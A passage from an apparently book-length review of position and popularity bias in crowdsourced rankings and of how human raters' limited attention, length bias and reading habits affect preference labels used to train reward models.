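Two members of that team ran an experiment with Tad Hogg to separate position from quality. For *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019), they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker had to pick the most correct answer to each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange forum for people learning English. Some questions came with two answers and others with eight.

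In one condition, with usable data from 270 workers, the answers appeared in random order without scores. In the other, with 228 workers, the answers were ranked by score, highest first. The instructions described each score as the number of people who had chosen that answer before, but the scores were random numbers generated separately for each worker. An answer's position therefore contained no information about its quality in either condition.

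Each worker received $0.50. The median time was 8 minutes without scores and 9.5 minutes with them, so the median worker earned less than $4 an hour. This was about half what the researchers had intended, because they had timed the task on themselves.

With eight answers and no scores, workers preferred those near the top. With two answers and no scores, they preferred the second, and the difference was too large to be chance. The researchers could not explain this. Therefore, position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of where it appears, doesn't always favour the first item. The direction found in long lists may not apply to pairs.

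Adding scores shifted workers' choices toward the top of the list in both cases. Workers chose the top answer 58% of the time when there were two, and one of the top four 68% of the time when there were eight. But the size of the score made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for position. For example, an answer in third place did about equally well whether its score was high or low. Workers seem to have been influenced by knowing that the list was ranked, which gave them a reason to trust the top answers.

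This conclusion is tentative because a higher score always came with a higher position, so the experiment could not fully separate their effects. It also seems to conflict with the grid version of Music Lab, where counts increased inequality even though the order was random. The number of items may explain the difference. Few people will listen to all 48 songs, so they need some way to decide which to try, whereas a worker comparing two answers can read both.

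### What the mouse tracking showed

Burghardt and colleagues also recorded when workers moved the mouse over each answer, as a rough measure of attention. Workers were more likely to choose an answer if they spent a larger share of their time with the mouse over it. When scores were visible, workers moved the mouse over the lower answers about 5% less often, so scores drew some attention away from those answers.

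Attention did not fully explain workers' preference for the top. The researchers calculated how often workers would choose each answer if their choices were proportional to the time their mouse spent on it. With eight answers, the preference for the top was stronger than this calculation predicted.

Mouse movement is an imperfect measure of reading. When there were eight answers, workers had moved the mouse over the answer they chose for less than a hundredth of a second in nearly 40% of choices. Some of these workers may have chosen without reading, but others may have read while scrolling with the mouse wheel, which the researchers deliberately left out of the measure. The researchers excluded these choices from the main comparison and found the same trends when they included them.

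### A change in the order of tied answers

Workers who earn fifty cents may care less about the answers than people who use a site by choice. Burghardt and colleagues used a change in how Stack Exchange ordered answers to look for the same bias among its own users. Until August 2009, answers with equal scores were listed from oldest to newest, and after that they were listed in random order. The researchers compared votes on pairs of tied answers on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, using 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it.

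When two answers were tied, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get the vote if it was always listed above the other than if their order was random. This advantage grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one won about 45% of the time when it was always listed first and 35% when the order was random. The random order put it first half the time, so it must have won only about 25% of the time when it was second. Being listed first instead of second therefore nearly doubled its chances.

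This is stronger evidence than the 2017 regressions because the tied answers had the same score and the site, not the voters, changed their order. It also shows that position bias isn't limited to poorly paid workers.

The researchers then compared the paid workers with users of Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. With two answers and visible scores, both groups chose the top answer about equally often. This is surprising because votes determined the top answer on the real site, whereas chance determined it in the experiment. The match does not prove that real users ignore quality when there are two answers, since different motives can produce the same percentage. With eight answers, real users favoured the top answer more than the workers did, so quality may have influenced their choices more.

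### Choosing between two answers of known quality

In a later experiment, reported in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues asked about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers questions with objectively correct answers, such as the number of dots in a picture. A third of the workers gave their own estimates, and the rest chose between two computer-generated answers shown in random order. Half of those who chose saw a label describing the top answer as the more popular one, although it was there by chance.

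Without the label, workers chose the top answer 52% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. With the label, the share rose to 59%. The earlier preference for the last of two answers did not reappear. The direction of the bias in pairs may depend on what people are comparing, since one task used numbers and the other used explanations of English grammar, which take longer to read.

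The researchers described these choices with a formula that has two kinds of error. A worker guesses at random with probability r. Otherwise, the worker takes the top answer regardless of its quality with probability p, and in the remaining cases picks whichever answer is closer to their own estimate. If s is the probability that the better answer is closer to that estimate, then

P(better answer chosen when it is on top) = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

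P(better answer chosen when it is second) = r/2 + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × s

In the experiment, each answer was equally likely to be on top, so the formula gives an estimate of how often position alone decided the choice. A 52% share for the top answer means workers chose it regardless of quality in about 4% of choices, and a 59% share means about 18%. The popularity label thus made a weak position bias more than four times as strong.

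### Recovering quality by shuffling the order

The table applies the formula to a pair in which 70% of workers would choose the better answer if they neither guessed nor favoured a position.

| Guessing (r) | Taking the top answer regardless (p) | Better answer on top | Better answer second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 79% | 49% | 64% |
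| 0 | 0.5 | 85% | 35% | 60% |

Guessing causes only attenuation, but position bias can make the worse answer win if it is always on top. When each worker sees the answers in random order, both answers benefit equally from the top position. Position bias then has the same effect as guessing (60% of workers choose the better answer in both the second and fourth rows), so more votes help again.

A site that puts the more popular answer on top does the opposite. If the worse answer takes an early lead, the better one can reliably overtake it only by winning more than half of the votes from second place. According to the formula, this requires

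s > 1 / (2 × (1 − p))

When p is 0.3, whichever answer gets ahead first can stay ahead unless the better answer is the natural choice of more than 71% of workers. Burghardt and colleagues found the same instability in simulations, where ranking by popularity reliably identified the better answer only when the difference in quality was large enough. They also designed an algorithm that corrects for position when estimating quality, and in simulations it did at least as well as ranking by popularity.

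The 2019 experiment offers some evidence that shuffling works with real text. Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions in which it had appeared. They then compared the popularity of the two oldest answers to each question when shown as a pair and when shown in a list of eight. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.74 with scores shown and 0.58 without. Workers therefore responded to something in the answers, despite the position bias, the low pay and the fake scores. The researchers suggest that sites trying to find good answers should at first shuffle the order for each user and hide the scores.

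The experiment had no independent check on which answers were correct, so it is only an assumption that the workers responded to quality. Shuffling would not remove a shared preference for long or confident answers.

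## What the market models predict when a rater must choose between two responses

In the market models, a person ends up choosing one item from the few in view, which is also what a rater does. Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, had their simulated users pick each message with a probability equal to its share of the total quality in the feed. (The errors that led to the paper's retraction did not affect this rule.) With only two messages, A and B, of qualities q_A and q_B, the rule becomes

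P(A chosen over B) = q_A / (q_A + q_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ln q_A − ln q_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the natural logarithm of quality as the score. If A has a quality of 0.9 and B a quality of 0.5, their scores are −0.105 and −0.693, a difference of 0.588, and users choose A 64% of the time.

The simulated users therefore choose between two items exactly as reward modelling assumes that raters do. They make random errors, but they are more likely to choose the better item in every pair, and only quality influences their choices. If popularity still diverges from quality in the simulation, the cause must be how items reach people and how the market counts their choices.

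### Who decides what people compare

Qiu and colleagues point out that a weaker message can win in a simulated feed by appearing more than once, because the feed contains whatever a user's neighbours share. If a feed holds one message of quality 0.9 and two copies of another of quality 0.5, the user reshares the weaker message 53% of the time (1.0 / 1.9), although it would lose a direct comparison. Each reshare puts more copies in other feeds.

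Rating software breaks this loop in three places. The developer, not the crowd, decides which two responses a rater sees, and each appears once. The rater usually can't see how others voted. Winning a comparison also doesn't make a response appear in more comparisons unless the developer arranges it.

Without the loop, random errors do little lasting damage. Suppose a developer draws pairs at random from a large pool of responses, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raters choose by the rule above. A response of quality 0.9 wins 67% of its comparisons, one of quality 0.5 wins 55%, and one of quality 0.1 wins 24%. The win rate always rises with quality, so with enough comparisons the ranking by wins matches the ranking by quality. But in the simulated social network, the same choice rule tracked quality less closely as the load of new items rose.

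Developers don't always draw pairs at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, treats selecting comparisons as an experimental design problem, in which the developer looks for the pairs and raters that will give the reward model the most information. Earlier choices can also affect later pairs. At Anthropic, for example, each conversation continued from the response the worker had picked. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a related observation by Dai and Fleisig that the language model changes while developers are still collecting data, which changes the responses available for comparison.

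These practices influence which responses raters compare, but they don't add votes to either side of a comparison. They also don't fix one kind of exposure failure, in which a better response gets no votes because the model never wrote it.

### Picking the best of a few

A more recent market model shows how much the outcome depends on how people come to see items. In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) model a catalogue of N items with a fixed order of quality. Users arrive one at a time, and each inspects K items and selects the best of them without error. The model represents limited attention only as a small K.

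Users inspect items drawn at random, and the draw can favour popular ones. The chance of drawing the item at popularity rank r is proportional to 1/r^c, the same formula that Nematzadeh and colleagues used for people who follow a popularity ranking. (Gaeta and colleagues write α for c.) If c is 0, every item is equally likely to be drawn. As c rises, users see popular items more often.

When c is 0, users need to inspect only two items for the popularity ranking to eventually match the quality ranking. With ten items there are 45 possible pairs. The best item wins all nine pairs that include it, the second-best wins eight, and so on down to the worst, which wins none. The best item therefore receives 20% of all choices and the second-best 17.8%. Because these shares never change and always rise with quality, the two rankings must eventually match. If users inspect only one item, quality doesn't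 affect their choice and any ranking can result.

Gaeta and colleagues show that the result holds for any mixture of users, provided that some of them inspect more than one item. If nine users in ten look at a single random item and take it, the best item's share falls to 11% and the second-best's to 10.8%. The order is still right because the careless users add votes to every item equally, which attenuates the differences between shares without reversing them.

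When a market selects items at random, users often see nothing good. With ten items and K = 2, the average choice has a quality rank of 7.3, where 10 is the best item, compared with 5.5 for choosing blindly. A shop would lose customers this way, but a labelling project can accept random selection because it pays people to look at poor responses in order to learn that they are poor.

### A little popularity bias can be worse than a lot

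Whenever c is positive, items that win are again seen more often, which helps them win more. Gaeta and colleagues calculated the smallest K that guarantees the right ranking in the long run. When c is greater than 0 and at most 1, this K grows without limit as the catalogue grows. With c at 1, inspecting three items is enough for catalogues of up to 19 items, but a catalogue of 50 requires four. On a film service with 100 titles and c around 0.5, each viewer would have to assess at least nine films.

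If users inspect fewer items than this, the ranking can settle permanently in the wrong order. With ten items, K = 2 and c = 1, it can settle in four different orders. One is correct, and the other three have the top two or three items out of order. These wrong orders are common in simulations, even when all items start equal.

The reason is easiest to see when K is 2. Suppose that the second-best of 100 items has taken the lead, the best is in second place, and c is 0.5. The best item would win every comparison between the two, but users see that pair less than once in 200 draws. Each usually faces a much weaker item and wins. The second-best item appears more often because it is in the lead. It therefore gets about 10% of all choices, compared with about 7.5% for the best item, and stays ahead even though no user makes a mistake.

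When c is well above 1, the required K is small again, because the two leading items are often shown together and the better one wins. But users then see little except the leaders, and the best item takes most of the market.

Rating avoids this problem for a second reason, which holds even if developers show some responses more often than others. The market ranks items by total wins, so an item benefits from being compared often with weak opponents. A Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of each response's opponents. In the example with 100 items, the best item never loses, so the model would rank it first no matter how rarely the two leading items were compared.

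Gaeta and colleagues also add "naïve" users, who ignore quality and take whichever item is currently the most popular. Even with c at 0, very few of them can spoil the ranking. The second-best item can hold first place once their share of all users exceeds

K(K − 1) / [N(N − 1) + K(K − 1)]

With ten items and K = 2, the limit is 2/92, or about 2.2%. It is so low because the best item leads by only 2.2 percentage points, and every naïve vote goes to the item on top. The limit falls to 0.02% with 100 items and K = 2, and rises to 18% with ten items and K = 5.

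This bound does not apply to ordinary rating. A naïve user can pick the bestseller from the whole catalogue, but a rater must choose between two assigned responses and has no popularity count to follow. The bound becomes relevant if the software marks one response as the favourite, for example by showing a label suggested by an AI model.

Assigning raters random pairs thus corresponds to the most favourable case that Gaeta and colleagues found, where c is 0 and K is 2. However, that result depends on the strong assumption that users always recognise the better of the items they inspect, and the paper lists imperfect evaluation among the things it leaves out. The assumption is in doubt when the responses are long and one contains a subtle error.

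### Choosing when attention has a price

Economists have a theory of how people choose when finding out which option is better takes effort. In Matějka and McKay (2015), *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a person starts with some beliefs about the options and can investigate any aspect of them before deciding. Each bit of information takes a fixed amount of effort, λ (lambda), so the total effort is proportional to how much the person expects to reduce their uncertainty. In bits, that reduction is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask.

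In the theory, a rater choosing between two responses should never spend attention on a distinction that would not affect the choice. Everything the rater learns therefore amounts to a verdict for one response or the other, and the probability of each verdict, given the true payoffs, fully describes the rater's strategy. P_i is the probability of choosing response i when its true payoff is v_i, and P0_i, the rater's predisposition, is the probability of choosing it before any investigation.

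Second, the rater weighs accuracy against effort. Making P_i depend more closely on the facts brings better choices but requires more information. At the best compromise, the quantity

v_i − λ × ln(P_i / P0_i)

is the same for both responses, because otherwise the rater could gain by shifting some probability from one to the other. Solving for P_i gives

P_i = P0_i × e^(v_i/λ) / (sum of P0_j × e^(v_j/λ) over both responses)

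or, in terms of the odds of choosing A over B,

ln(P_A / P_B) = ln(P0_A / P0_B) + (v_A − v_B) / λ

The second form has the same structure as Xing's formula, η + β × Δ. The default η comes from the predispositions, and attention β is 1/λ. Xing started from the theory and then let η include other influences, such as position and format.

If the rater has no reason to favour either response before reading, the two predispositions are equal and the first term disappears, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with the payoff difference divided by λ. With a difference of 2, the rater picks the better response 88% of the time when λ is 1 and 62% when λ is 4. The figure never drops below 50%, however large λ is, so limited attention alone causes only attenuation.

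*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the traditional justification of the formula, which adds a random disturbance to the value each rater places on each response. This account treats errors as noise in the rater's valuation and doesn't explain why some pairs would have more noise than others. In Matějka and McKay's account, errors come from facts that the rater did not find worth checking.

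### When raters expect longer responses to be better

The result changes if raters can tell something about the responses at a glance. Suppose a rater has learned that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and that the better one is always ahead by 2. These numbers are illustrative, but the predispositions follow from Matějka and McKay's conditions for the best strategy. The table compares how often this rater picks the better response with how often a rater who doesn't expect length to predict quality does.

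| Attention cost (λ) | No expectation about length | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better | Average with the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 96% | 70% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 97% | 16% | 73% |
| 4 | 62% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

When attention takes little effort, the expectation makes a moderate difference. As attention takes more effort, the rater reads less and relies more on length. Once λ exceeds about 2.4, reading is no longer worth the effort, and the rater always chooses the longer response.

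At a cost of 4, the rater who follows length is right more often than the one without expectations (70% against 62%), so the shortcut makes sense for an individual. But raters without expectations make errors on all kinds of pairs, and these errors cancel out when many such raters vote, so a large panel would identify the better response in every pair. Although their individual labels are more accurate, a large panel of raters who follow length would be wrong about every pair in which the shorter response is better, which is 30% of the total.

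The theory assumes that raters divide their attention optimally, but nobody has shown that people who label responses do this. It also assumes that every bit of information takes the same effort to acquire, whatever it is about. A rater can see at once which response is longer, while checking a citation may take minutes. This difference in effort should make real raters rely more on surface cues than the formula implies.

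The payoff in the formula is whatever the rater cares about. Matějka and McKay note that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by that constant. A rater who cares half as much about being right therefore behaves like one whose cost of information is twice as high. Pay and checks can improve labels by making raters care more about being right, even if the responses are no easier to judge.

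### Attentive and hurried raters in one dataset

Real datasets probably contain a mixture of careful and careless judgments. As an illustration, take a pair in which the shorter response is clearly better. Attentive raters choose it 88% of the time. Hurried raters don't compare the content at all and lean toward length, so they choose it only 27% of the time. (In Xing's formula, the attentive raters have a β of 1 and no default, and the hurried ones have a β of 0 and a default of −1.) If a is the share of attentive judgments, the share of votes for the better response is

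0.88 × a + 0.27 × (1 − a)

This exceeds 50% only if a is more than about 0.38, so the better response can win the vote even when most judgments are hurried. The threshold depends on how strongly the hurried raters lean toward the longer response. If they chose at random, any share of attentive judgments would be enough, as in the model by Gaeta and colleagues. If they always chose the longer response, the attentive share would have to exceed 57%.

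A reward model has access only to the combined votes. When 60% of judgments are attentive, the better response gets 64% of the votes, and the fitted score difference is 0.56 instead of 2. When 30% are attentive, the better response gets 45% of the votes, and the reward model scores the worse response higher. The attentive share is measured over judgments, not raters, because one rater may read the first pair of the day closely and skim the fiftieth.

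When the longer response is the better one, the same hurried raters choose it 73% of the time. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and 30% of judgments are attentive. About 68% of all labels then favour the better response. Yet most labels are still wrong on every pair in which the shorter response is better, and an overall accuracy figure would hide this.

This failure can occur without any of the mechanisms in the market models. The raters see the same two responses and vote without knowing each other's choices. Independent voting prevents one early mistake from spreading, but it does not protect against many raters taking the same shortcut.

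### Why more labels help in one case only

The next table gives the probability that the majority picks the better response for two groups of raters judging a pair with a true difference of 2. In the first group, everyone is short of attention but nobody has a predisposition, so each vote has a 62% chance of being right. The second group is the mixture with 30% attentive judgments, in which each vote has a 45% chance of being right.

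| Votes on the pair | Little attention, no predisposition | 30% attentive, the rest lean toward length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% |
| 9 | 78% | 38% |
| 101 | 99% | 17% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 0.1% |

As votes accumulate, the observed share approaches its expected value, with a typical error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. In the first group that value is above 50%, so the majority is eventually right. In the second it is below 50%, so a single vote is more likely to be right than the majority of a thousand votes.

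The same logic applies across pairs when each has only one label. Coin-flip errors largely cancel, while a habit of favouring length biases the labels in the same direction across many pairs. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry formula can absorb such a habit completely. If raters give every response a bonus for its format, and attention is the same everywhere, the fitted score is β times the true quality, plus the bonus. The model then predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the habit.

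A common refinement, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives each rater a separate reliability parameter β. This helps with people who click at random, since their β will be close to zero and their labels will count for little. But it can't describe the hurried raters in the example. No single β fits them, because they choose the better response less than half the time when it is the shorter one and more than half the time otherwise.

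Correcting a bias requires information from outside the labels about which labels to distrust. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to get this information from a language model. The model estimated how likely each recorded choice was to reflect a known cognitive bias, and the researchers reduced β for the choices that seemed biased. The estimate depended on the choice as well as the question, so a rater who avoided an obvious bias kept full weight.

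The researchers tested the method on questions written to provoke specific errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, and made the biased answer the preferred one in three quarters of the training labels. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. This is promising because adding more labels of the same kind could only have made things worse. But the biased labels were simulated, the questions had known answers, and the researchers used some of those answers to tune the method. A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts raters take would have less information for tuning it.

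### Uneven attention across pairs

So far each example has concerned a single pair. A further problem appears when raters notice some differences more easily than others, and it can arise without any bias toward length or format. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true qualities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In one version of it, raters choose as follows:

- A over B, 60% of the time
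- A over C, 60% of the time
- B over C, 88% of the time

Most raters choose the better response in each pair. B's advantage over C is easy to notice, perhaps because C ignores an instruction that B follows. A's advantage over C is larger but harder to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. It therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B.

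The fit goes wrong because the Bradley–Terry formula requires the score difference between A and C to equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. In these votes, the differences between A and B and between B and C add up to 2.4, but the difference between A and C is only 0.4. No set of scores can reproduce all three differences, so any fit gets at least one of them wrong.

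The compromise follows Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks options by their average win rate against the alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting produces this ranking when choices depend on something the model can't observe. Whether a judgment was attentive or hurried is one such factor. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% of those with C, an average of 64%, while A averages 60%, so B ranks above A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes a known weakness of Borda count, that it can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head.

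Assigning the pairs rules out cumulative advantage, but the result still depends on which pairs are compared and how often. If the developer collected twice as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first, even though the raters' behaviour would be exactly the same.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the voting pattern unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). A single score per model still captured nearly everything in the votes, and the excess over chance weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side.

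The test also doesn't identify the cause. Chatbot Arena combines votes from many people on many different prompts, and mixing their preferences can create inconsistencies even if everyone pays full attention. The excess appeared to be largest for programming questions, which are hard to judge, and was absent for mathematics. However, each category had too few votes for a firm conclusion.

### What the labels cannot reveal

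Such tests remain inconclusive because different explanations can produce the same choices. For example, 62% of raters would choose A if A were better by 2 and the difficulty of attention were 4, if A were better by 0.5 and the difficulty were 1, or if the two responses were equally good and raters were slightly predisposed toward A. Xing proves that the problem extends to whole datasets. For any ranking of the responses, however absurd, some combination of attention and defaults would produce exactly the observed votes. Researchers need assumptions or measurements beyond the choices to rule out the absurd rankings.

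One candidate is the time a person takes to choose. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known for each choice. Participants' sensitivity to this difference varied by a factor of six. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time contained some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

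Response times would be harder to interpret for preference labels than for comparisons of two bars. People can take in two bars at a glance, so a fast answer suggests an easy choice. A fast answer about two long responses may mean that one was obviously better or that the rater read neither.

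## How much of each response raters read, and what they judge by

Researchers can record which words a rater looks at to tell whether the rater found the choice easy or skipped some of the text. Three teams did this in 2025 and 2026. Others have analysed large collections of votes to find which features of a response win votes.

### Reading through blurred text

For the PreferRead dataset, de Langis and colleagues blurred the prompt and both responses except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what a person was reading. They counted a word as covered if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, long enough to rule out most accidental passes.

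The 300 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each received $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Prompts averaged 84 words, chosen responses 142 and rejected responses 130.

Participants covered about 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of those in the responses. They may have missed less of the content than of the words, because readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". A rater can also sensibly reject a rambling response without finishing it.

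Participants skipped few words near the start of a response and more toward the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6), although the rejected responses were shorter. This suggests that many participants made up their minds partway through. These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping than the coverage figure does, since 45% of 130 words would be about 58.

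In 54% of trials, participants returned to text they had already left. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, apparently to confirm the decision. This last look can reveal a fault in the chosen response, but participants would still miss any strength in the unread ending of the other one.

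### Why similar coverage does not make the labels right

Agreement between the three raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Average coverage was 58% among raters who agreed and 57% among those who disagreed, a difference well within chance. If skimming mainly added random error, the raters who disagreed should have read clearly less.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that every unread sentence makes a label less reliable. But it can't show whether the labels were correct, because PreferRead has no correct answers to compare them with, and two raters who both stop reading before an error in the last line can still agree.

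The difficulty of a pair also affects how much people read. Raters can stop early and still agree when one response is obviously worse, but they may read everything and still disagree when the two are close. Easy pairs would therefore associate agreement with low coverage, which could hide a benefit of careful reading on difficult pairs. Consistent with this explanation, raters who disagreed spent slightly longer on each word (338 milliseconds against 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. Harder pairs are a more likely cause of the disagreement than slower reading.

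Coverage also measures how many words people read, not which ones. De Langis and colleagues calculated how many words two raters had both dwelt on, as a share of all the words that either had dwelt on. The overlap averaged 16% for raters who agreed and 13% for raters who disagreed. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but both figures are low. Two people who judge the same pair of responses can read the same amount of text and base their choices on different parts of it.

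The task was also easier than much commercial rating. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the conversations, and the average trial had 356 words, about a third of the length of the average comparison in Wang and colleagues' dataset. Ten pairs are too few to show what happens after a hundred. The blurred text may also have changed how people read. In a pilot study, some participants complained that it slowed them down, while others said the small window helped them concentrate.

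### Eye tracking with short and long responses

A laboratory study suggests that 55% coverage can be consistent with careful reading, at least of short responses. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they compared responses averaging 58 words. All the participants had at least a master's degree, and they could decline prompts they didn't know enough about. Even so, the eye tracker recorded no fixation, or pause of the eyes, on about 51% of the words. Some of these gaps may be measurement error, because the software had to assign each fixation to the nearest word.

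Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This may not contradict PreferRead, where people skipped more of the response they rejected, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "chosen" and "rejected" from the original dataset, not from their participants' own choices. The rejected responses were also shorter, and a person can read the beginning of a response slowly and still skip its end.

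Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, studied longer responses in a more natural setting. They analysed data from 59 Mechanical Turk workers, who picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models at least three questions on each. In about half of the tasks, the workers compared two responses side by side. The software tracked their gaze through their webcams and recorded their mouse movements.

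On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. With short responses, they reached the end quickly and went back over what they had read. With longer ones, they spent more time near the beginning. Part of this is unavoidable, since a long text takes longer to read at any speed. But workers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier passages, and some barely read the response at all.

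The study can't show how common such non-readers are, because it probably excluded some of the least attentive workers. Chang and colleagues flagged 39 of the original 83 workers because too little of their recorded gaze fell on the text, and removed 24 of them after also checking their written summaries. Poor webcams may explain some of these cases.

The further workers read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues suggest that people tend to finish what they like. People may also prefer the response they have read more of because they miss strengths in the unread part of the other. These data cannot separate the two explanations, but only the second would harm the labels, by rewarding responses with strong openings.

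### What wins votes when accuracy is equal

If raters often decide before they finish reading, features they can notice early should influence their choices. The best recent estimates of this influence come from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), which analysed about 128,000 comparisons made on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in 2024 and 2025. A language model scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each contributed to a response's chance of winning, holding the others constant.

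The table converts their estimates into win rates for an average user. The two responses in each row differ only in the way described.

| Difference between the responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Includes a table | 54% |
| Includes emoji | 52% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 51% |
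| One standard deviation more bullet points | 51% |

Accuracy matters most, but mainly when responses differ greatly in accuracy. One standard deviation in length is roughly a threefold difference, judging by the spread in the data. According to these estimates, a response with an accuracy of 7 would beat a perfectly accurate response a third as long about 52% of the time. A response with an accuracy of 3 would win only 29% of the time with the same length advantage. Voters seem to notice serious errors, or at least to mind them, while extra length can make up for a minor one.

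The accuracy scores are imperfect. When a second language model scored a sample of responses, it often disagreed with the first about those in the middle of the scale. If the scores miss some real differences in accuracy, the estimates understate how much voters care about accuracy and may attribute some of its effect to length.

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. This figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate responses. They also treated every vote as independent, so they could not tell whether the same people ignored accuracy every time. The result could be similar if everyone checked some answers and skimmed others.

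Other data confirm that longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, but not how much length and formatting each contribute. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare chatbots that AI agents had trained, and counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers. The longer answer still won 72% of the decisive votes, though much of this may reflect other differences between the chatbots and their answers. When the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which chatbot wrote each answer, the effect of length was small enough to be chance in the first round but clearly positive in the second. Bold text had a positive effect in the first round and none in the second. The estimates for individual features are unstable because each analysis used only about a thousand votes or fewer, and long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text.

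A much larger sample has the same problem in a milder form. For *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. With only formatting in the model, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 19%. With length, readability and vocabulary added, the figure fell to 11%, which turns an even contest into a win rate of about 53%. Length raised the odds by 8%, and variety of vocabulary, which raters can't see at a glance, raised them by 17%.

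People also seem to favor longer responses more than some automatic judges do. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that language models scored longer responses lower than people did, both on Chatbot Arena and on a second set of human ratings.

### Confidence and agreement with the user

The Arena votes give little evidence that raters, on average, favour responses for their confident tone. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model label responses as tentative or assertive in tone. Against otherwise identical responses with neither label, tentative ones won about 48% of the time and assertive ones about 49%. Users' tastes differed, and by these estimates more than a third would favour a tentative response.

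The analysis estimates a single average effect of tone across all levels of accuracy, so it doesn't show whether confidence helps a wrong answer pass for a right one, which is the most important case. Testing this would require comparing votes on the same false claim worded confidently and hesitantly.

An experiment offers more direct evidence about agreement with the user, often called sycophancy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. The model then rewrote each result to remove the exaggerated feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, a difference in people's choices was less likely to come from the rewriting itself. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

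To test whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, the researchers used questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more flattering version only about half the time. With 100 pairs, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so people could still have a modest preference for flattery. The judges were also reading replies to opinions that were not their own. People who rate replies in their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, may find agreement more welcome.

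Across all five features, people were on average slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12). By contrast, in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from an ordinary preference dataset used to train reward models, raters chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

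In ordinary pairs, a longer or better-organised response often comes from a more capable model and contains more information, whereas the extra words in the rewritten pairs were supposed to add nothing. People showed little enthusiasm for the rewrites, which suggests that they don't reward every kind of exaggeration, even though the same features are associated with winning in ordinary pairs. List formatting may be an exception. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred lists and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people apparently preferred lists too.

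### Lawyers and doctors as raters

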